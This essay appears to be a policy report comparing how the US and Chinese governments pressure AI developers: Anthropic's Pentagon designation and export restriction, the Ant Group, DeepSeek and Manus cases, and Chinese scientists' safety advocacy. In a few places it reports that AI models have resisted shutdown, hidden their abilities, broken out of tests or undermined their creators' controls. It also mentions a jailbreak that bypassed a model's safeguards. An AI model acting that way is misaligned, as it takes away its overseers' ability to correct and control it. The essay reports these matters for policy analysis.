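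The evidence on motive is more mixed than the ruling suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract terms, which looks more like pressure to sign than punishment for speaking. But Amodei had been publicly arguing for limits on military AI since January. Pressure to sign also doesn't explain why an assessment of sabotage risk included complaints about press coverage.

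The rest of the ruling depends less on motive. Lin found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

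Three judges on the D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In their order, reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the dangers of interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

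At a hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company might justify the designation. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

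That ruling is defensible, because judges are badly placed to decide which suppliers an army can rely on, and losing a customer is a lighter penalty than a ban on sales. But all large language models are somewhat unpredictable, so a defence secretary could use the court's reasoning against any AI developer he distrusted. CCIA, one of the trade associations that had backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

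On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

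For now, Anthropic has won against the wider bans but lost on military contracts. A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was probably relying on the designation under the 2018 law, which was not at issue in Lin's case.

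### The removal of Collin Burns

Anthropic's dispute with the administration also affected a former employee, Collin Burns, who headed CAISI for four days in April 2026. Burns had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House removed Burns when it learned about the past work at Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

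The Commerce Department gave a milder account. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The official did not really explain why, so the statement does not contradict the *Post*.

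An administration may want the official who tests AI companies' models to have no ties to those companies, particularly one that is suing the government. But people who can test frontier models often learned how at the companies that build them, so a rule against hiring them would leave CAISI short of expertise. The complaint here also seems to have been about Anthropic in particular. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director, the third person to lead the office since April.

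### The executive order of 2 June

The administration was gentler with the industry as a whole. Its June order on frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, places the voluntary 30-day review before the release to "trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model first. On that reading, officials would see a covered model before any outside customer.

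The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thinks it builds significant government machinery, and a later administration could make the same tests compulsory. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether officials had assessed a model fairly. The obvious justification for the secrecy is that a published list of the tests might help attackers as well as developers.

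Technology executives probably helped to weaken the order. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft with the 90-day review also dated from May, according to a Politico report cited by the law firm King & Spalding. The calls came before the delay and the shorter review, and that timing is better evidence of influence than the two drafts alone. It isn't clear who asked for 30 days.

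### The export restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after promising not to require licences, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News.

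The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, had limits on tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic then switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

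A rule based on citizenship was poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The rule did address the government's other worry, that a foreign intelligence service might exploit the model. Personal relations may also have played a part. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, cites an Axios report that blamed personality clashes, but the report relied heavily on anonymous sources close to each side, and Willison calls it gossip.

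Anthropic sent senior safety staff to meet Commerce officials on 15 June, according to the same report. Commerce later allowed access for certain trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick had imposed the restriction himself, and it ended without a court ruling on whether it was legal. CAISI cannot stop the release of a model, but Commerce, its parent department, had found a way to do so through export controls.

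### Where the legal protection ran out

Anthropic did several things in 2026 that would be very dangerous for a Chinese company. Amodei publicly rejected a demand from the defence secretary. The company sued and won an injunction 17 days later. It kept selling its models, including to parts of the government that Trump had told to drop them. In the month of the ban, it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI rules. In China, Ant Group lost its stock market listing after Jack Ma criticised the government, and companies have little chance of winning in court.

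The injunction came too late to prevent all the damage. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company still had its federal contracts, both of which Lin attributed to the injunction.

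American law protected Anthropic best when officials punished it for speaking, and much less when the government acted as a customer or invoked national security. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a product, and the White House can replace the head of CAISI. The 2018 export-control law also exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

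| Measure | Who proposed it | Who could block it | What developers got changed | Cost to those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation and wider bans | Hegseth and Trump | Courts; Congress by statute | Lin struck down the wider bans and one designation; the other stands | Anthropic lost business and remains shut out of military contracts |
| Removal of Burns | White House, according to the *Post* | Nobody outside the executive branch | Nothing | Burns lost the job over past work at Anthropic |
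| June executive order | White House | Trump, who delayed it; Congress by statute | A shorter voluntary review, probably after executives' calls | None known |
| Export restriction | Commerce Department | Trump; courts on limited grounds | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | Anthropic switched off two models for all customers |

Anthropic also had bargaining power that most companies lack. The government wanted Mythos for its own cyber defences, and by 17 April Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials. A smaller developer that depended on one federal contract would have had the same right to sue, but it might have run out of money before a court ruled.

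## How Beijing treats AI founders: Ant Group, DeepSeek and Manus

Chinese officials can control a technology founder without going to court. In November 2020 they stopped Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2026 they made Meta give up Manus, an AI start-up it had already bought, and reportedly kept Manus's founders in China for months. But China's leaders also invite founders to meetings, and state-backed institutions invest in their companies.

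### Ant Group and the cost of a speech

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment service Alipay. By 2020 it was also arranging consumer loans on a huge scale, using data on people's spending to decide who could borrow. Banks supplied nearly all the money, and Ant kept about 2 percent of the loans on its own books. It planned to raise at least $34 billion by listing shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November that year.

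On 24 October Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, spoke at a financial conference in Shanghai. He said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral, and he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to an old people's club. He argued that regulators were managing a new industry with yesterday's methods. China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, had told the same conference to put financial safety first.

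On 2 November the central bank and three other agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing the meeting and the change in regulation. Unnamed officials later told The Wall Street Journal that Xi Jinping had made the decision to stop the listing himself.

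Ma is usually said to have lost the listing because of his speech. That seems the best explanation for the timing, because regulators had approved the listing even though Ant had disclosed its loans in its prospectus. But the loans explain much of what regulators demanded afterwards. Any bank regulator would worry about a company that arranges so many loans and bears so little of the risk, and officials had probably been working on the draft rules for longer than nine days.

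Ma was not seen in public for three months after the speech, though nobody charged him with a crime. The penalties against his companies continued for almost three years. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Regulators also made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan (almost $1 billion).

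Other founders reportedly learned to keep quiet. In 2021 Colin Huang left the chairmanship of the retailer Pinduoduo, and Zhang Yiming announced that he would step down as chief executive of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both gave personal reasons, and regulators were pressuring the whole industry at the time, so it's hard to say how much Ant's fate influenced either decision.

The government softened its tone the following year. In May 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He told the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference that the state should support technology platforms and their share listings at home and abroad, according to DigiChina's *Liu He* (2022), a translation of the official account.

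### What the official record says about DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded the AI developer DeepSeek in Hangzhou and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 he attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's draft annual report. State media summarised the premier's remarks but did not publish Liang's. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the meeting, a week before its success caused a crash in American technology shares, so officials had noticed Liang before most foreign investors did.

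Four weeks later, on 17 February, Xi held a symposium for private entrepreneurs. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025), a translation with commentary, names six speakers, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. It lists Liang only among those visible in state television footage, along with Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma. The party's journal *Qiushi* published the main part of Xi's speech six months later.

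Xi promised the entrepreneurs equal access to markets, payment of the debts that governments and state companies owed them, and fewer arbitrary fines and inspections. He also told them to "be grateful for the great era and for the Party's policies". He said the state would protect their "lawful rights and interests", but not illegal gains. Ma's invitation may have reassured founders more than anything Xi said, because it showed that a man the state had humbled could return to favour.

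Liang has access to China's leaders, but neither meeting is evidence that he has influenced policy. He rarely speaks in public, and only a couple of photographs of him circulate online, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). In one of his few known comments on policy, he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. He was complaining about American policy, which is a safe subject for a Chinese founder.

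### What anonymous sources say about DeepSeek

The evidence for travel restrictions is much weaker. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of important DeepSeek employees, especially researchers, to stop them leaving China without approval. According to NDTV, the same report said the government was helping to decide who could invest in DeepSeek. The Decoder, a technology news site, cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the travel rule came from the company or the state. The Decoder also cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

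In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the passport rule had spread to senior researchers at other private AI companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarises the report and calls the practice an informal exit ban without judicial review. Employers reportedly justify it by saying their researchers may know state or commercial secrets. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI, another leading developer, had commented when the article appeared.

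Three news organisations have published similar accounts over fourteen months, so some restrictions probably exist. It is much less certain who ordered them. A company has its own reasons to stop rivals from hiring its best researchers, and a founder who knows what officials want may act before they ask.

A purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in May 2026 spread on Chinese social media that July. In it, he discussed his open-source strategy, Huawei's chips and the American lead in computing power. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was genuine. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, called parts of it sensitive and printed only a selection.

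Liang then told prospective investors to wait, and DeepSeek suspended a funding round that would have valued it at about $71 billion, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Liang was reportedly frustrated that someone had shared his remarks without permission. There is no report that officials demanded the pause. Ma's example may partly explain Liang's silence on policy, but Liang was reclusive before he became famous, and Feng presents restraint as part of Liang's business philosophy.

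### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025, and the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round soon afterwards. That summer Butterfly Effect laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that this let it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, so American policy was probably part of why it left.

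On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which reportedly paid about $2 billion. The legal publisher Chambers points out that, on paper, the deal took place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singapore company.

Two Chinese agencies intervened under different rules. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). Meta replied in March that the deal was legal and that it expected a positive outcome (Quartz, 2026).

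On 27 April, however, an office under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, banned the acquisition through a procedure for foreign investment in China. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The procedure comes from security review measures that took effect in 2021. Foreign investors must report in advance before taking control of a business in certain fields, including "key technologies" and important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half the shares or having enough votes to sway major decisions, according to a company prospectus published by HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. The ban on Meta's acquisition of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the measures, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou,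 2026).

The order applied rules on investment in China to a company in Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no legal entity. It infers that regulators were looking past the company's legal structure to the Chinese business behind it. The founders were Chinese, and their engineers had built the product in Beijing and Wuhan.

Nobody could challenge this reasoning in a Chinese court, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. American courts also cannot review a president's decision to block a foreign takeover, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government must show the affected company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

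The state broadcaster CGTN defended the ban by arguing that "clear security boundaries" help law-abiding foreign investors plan for the long term. That would be a good argument if the NDRC had explained where the boundary was, but lawyers have to guess whether the problem was the founders' nationality, the origin of the code or the move to Singapore.

### The founders' detention in China and the buyback

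Xiao Hong, Manus's chief executive, and Ji Yichao, its chief scientist, went to Beijing in March to meet regulators. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that the authorities then stopped them from leaving the country, according to Quartz. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of any such ban, according to a headline linked from Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The Financial Times later reported the same restriction.

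China's 2012 exit and entry law lets government departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security or interests, a standard broad enough to cover almost any dispute over advanced technology. None of the reports identifies the legal basis for holding Xiao and Ji.

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion towards buying the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

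The terms reported in July were milder. Tencent would become the largest shareholder without taking control, other early investors would join it, and Benchmark would leave. Manus would remain an independent Singapore company, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*, which cites the Financial Times. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reports that regulators told Manus its business would not suffer once it had separated from Meta.

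In August Xiao told employees he intended to return to Singapore soon, and Beijing planned to lift the travel ban. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese report based on the Financial Times, adds that regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the separation. Manus became independent again on 1 September, with Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao in charge. Caixin cites market sources who put the buyback at $2 billion, the price Meta had reportedly paid. It is not clear whether Xiao has left China since. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reports that the company was competing in the Chinese market again by October.

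International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, on the lesson for other founders: "if you start in China, you stay in China." Some companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. The Next Web reports that Moonshot is considering moving its legal home back to mainland China.

### How officials control founders

Beijing's strongest tool is probably its power to withhold approval. A Chinese company may need permission to sell shares, accept a foreign buyer or open a chatbot to the public. Officials intervened in Ant's listing after it had been approved and in Manus's sale after it had apparently closed, so founders can't treat even a finished deal as safe. The Next Web reported that in late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money in coming funding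 rounds unless they had clearance.

Exit controls, which restrict people rather than companies, are particularly effective against AI developers because so much of a young company's value lies in what a few people know. Meta could keep former Manus employees working in Singapore, but Xiao and Ji were in China.

State investment is a gentler tool. The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) from the third phase of the "Big Fund", which the government created to build a domestic chip industry. Liang himself led DeepSeek's first outside funding round in 2026, which observers had expected the Big Fund to lead. He put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). State-backed institutions joined other investors in a further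 round of nearly $16 billion that October (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*).

Governments are also customers. The Decoder notes that local governments began using DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Because anyone can download the models for free, this may have brought the company more prestige than revenue. Losing official customers would do much more harm to a company that sells surveillance software or cloud computing mainly to the state.

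Party committees and seats in the national congresses seem less important in these three cases. A party cell gives officials information and a voice inside a company, but cells don't play a major part in any account of the Ant, DeepSeek or Manus affairs. Jack Ma's party membership did not save Ant's listing. A congress seat brings access and status, but the party can withdraw it. Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li lost theirs in 2023, when more chip industry executives joined.

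### Whether the state bargains with founders

The opposing view is that Beijing needs these companies too much to simply give them orders. Xi's figures support this view. He told the 2025 symposium that private companies make up more than 92 percent of Chinese enterprises, pay over half the taxes and provide over 80 percent of urban jobs. He also said his promises on debts and market access addressed the problems entrepreneurs raised most often, which suggests their complaints had some effect on economic policy.

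In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) describes China's approach as "platform state capitalism", a term she developed with S. Alex Yang of London Business School. They compare the government to the operator of a large digital platform. In their account, the government attracts companies with subsidies and other incentives, regulates how they deal with one another, and uses strict exit controls to stop them from taking their technology elsewhere. On this view, a stake in DeepSeek helps the state coordinate the company's work with that of Chinese chipmakers.

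This fits Manus very well. The state let the company grow and intervened when Meta, an American company, bought it. Once Meta had left, the state allowed the founders to resume control, which strongly suggests that punishing them was not its only aim.

The theory is less convincing on DeepSeek. Zhang notes that DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips while state investors were still negotiating, so their money can't have been the main cause. American export controls gave Liang a strong commercial reason to do it anyway. The comparison with a platform also makes the relationship sound more voluntary than it is, because the state can stop founders from traveling, a power no online marketplace has over its merchants.

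The three cases suggest that founders can bargain over terms but not over whether the state gets its way:

| | Ant Group | DeepSeek | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the measure | Financial regulators; Xi himself, according to The Wall Street Journal | Unclear whether the company or officials restricted travel | Commerce Ministry opened the review; an NDRC office issued the ban |
| Who could block it | The party leadership | Liang, if the rule was his own; otherwise the party leadership | The party leadership; the law allows no appeal |
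| What the company got changed | No known concession on the listing or the restructuring | No known change to the travel rule; Liang kept control when he took outside money | The reported terms let Manus stay in Singapore and keep its founders |
| Cost to those who disagreed | Ma lost the listing and later control of Ant | No known open dissent; staff reportedly gave up their passports | The founders lost the sale and reportedly could not leave China for months |

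The last row shows how Ma's case differs from that of the Manus founders. Ma had publicly attacked regulators. Xiao and Ji had not criticised anyone, as far as is known, but reportedly lost their freedom to travel because they sold their company to a foreign buyer. A Chinese founder who stays out of politics, as Liang does, avoids the risk that comes with criticising regulators but could still face restrictions for selling to a foreign buyer.

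## Chinese AI scientists as government advisers

In China, scientists with state posts carry warnings about frontier AI to the country's leaders. In the United States, these warnings have come mostly from company heads such as Altman and Amodei. In April 2025, for example, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, on AI. Three months later he told a conference in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Scientists like Zheng have helped establish a national AI safety body and have probably influenced official guidance, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

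### The scientists and their posts

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads two computing and AI schools at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He is quoted in the fullest study of these scientists, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A year later, in an interview published as *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), Yao said he was concerned that AI models lack the theoretical guarantees that come with traditional algorithms.

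Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms call for keeping AI under human control. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

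Zhang Yaqin was president of Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He is known for the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a diagonal line on a graph. He also proposed yellow lines to warn of a dangerous ability and red lines that no system should cross.

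These posts matter because academics are among the main people who spread policy ideas in China, and many advise senior leaders. But the state also has some control over the universities. Their presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, so research priorities tend to follow national ones.

Chinese company heads occasionally discuss the risks of AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, responded to American warnings by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose such risks, and said developers might need to "speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks too. Unlike Altman in 2023, neither man was asking the government for new limits.

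Scientists and companies are not completely separate, since Zhang came from Baidu and Yao's undergraduate programme has trained founders of leading start-ups. But these scientists usually talk about catastrophe in their role as professors.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and each meeting has produced a joint statement.

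Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recounts that the Beijing statement of 2024 proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, urged governments to support AI safety institutes and prepare for emergencies. In July 2025, the Shanghai meeting's statement warned that some existing systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Its signatories included Yao, Xue and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun.

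The April 2026 statement from London was the most specific. The participants predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that previously only states had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reproduces the text, shows that they wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them.

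Yao, Zhang and Xue have also written with Western colleagues outside these meetings. Their 2024 *Science* paper with Bengio, Hinton and others, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

This international standing helps the scientists reach officials at home. Around the 2025 Shanghai conference, Yao and the British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, they discussed safety, but it does not specify which risks. The meeting is therefore evidence that the scientists can reach senior officials, but not that they influence them.

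### How CnAISDA came about

The idea for China's national AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), came partly from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China also attended at Bletchley Park in England. Other countries followed, and their institutes began to work together.

Chinese scientists began to press for their own institute in 2024. Several spoke in favour of one at a conference in Beijing in June. In July, Yao and Zhang publicly called for China to join the growing group, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*. The same month, the party's Central Committee set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but didn't say which risks it meant.

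Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent the Chinese safety institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but the government announced nothing for months. Meanwhile, existing safety institutes elsewhere formed an international network without China, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains.

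CnAISDA made its public debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the event. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations rather than an institute in the usual sense. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry (MIIT). Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues argue that this form let the Chinese government avoid choosing a winner among the competing groups. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests, less generously, that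 the loose structure may simply reflect a lack of unified leadership and a government that had not decided what it wanted. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that hasn't decided what it wants has good reason not to choose a winner.

As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. It did not test models, although some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad, but the US government restricts exports to one member, the Beijing Academy, which could make American institutions wary of working with the network.

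The network also presents itself differently at home and abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity. The Chinese version calls for warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds.

An official first confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA in July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Huo also praised Zhou's 45-degree law, so at least one of the scientists' ideas had reached an official whose main concern is growth.

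The founding of CnAISDA is good evidence that the scientists have influence, since they publicly asked for such a body and got one within eight months. But they got much less than Britain's scientists did. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mostly to take part in international discussions, and its English-only website fits that explanation well.

### Loss of control in official documents

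"Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. As recently as 2025, Chinese scholars had no settled definition of the term as applied to AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the centre that Fu leads. Officials were already writing about the danger by then. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the CAC:

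| Version | What it says about loss of control | Some of the responses it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | General technical and governance measures |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Humans keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
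| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend; some models have resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests | A risk-management plan for AI agents; study of shared rules on catastrophic risks |

None of the three is binding. Version 2.0 made the largest change in principle by adding "trustworthy application and the prevention of the loss of control" to its governing principles (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to leave sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data.

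Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that universities, companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and technical bodies close to the government contributed to version 2.0. They think version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it has an official English translation. The first version had already led to technical standards, and ten days after the second appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

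Some of the framework's wording resembles the scientists' earlier statements. The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues named self-copying and power-seeking as red lines months before version 1.0 of the framework warned of both. The scientists may have influenced the framework, but foreign researchers had been discussing the same dangers for years, so officials could have learned of them elsewhere.

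A better case is Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He divided AI's risks into "inherent and secondary" ones, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. Version 2.0 had introduced a category of "derivative" risks ten months earlier, and "derivative" and "secondary" translate the same Chinese word. Xi's term probably came from that technical document, though the document had many authors and nobody can credit a particular scientist.

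Wording also passes from leaders to experts. After Zheng's briefing in April 2025, the Politburo's official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the same three measures. Experts who write official guidance are partly repeating what leaders have already approved, so their own influence is hard to isolate.

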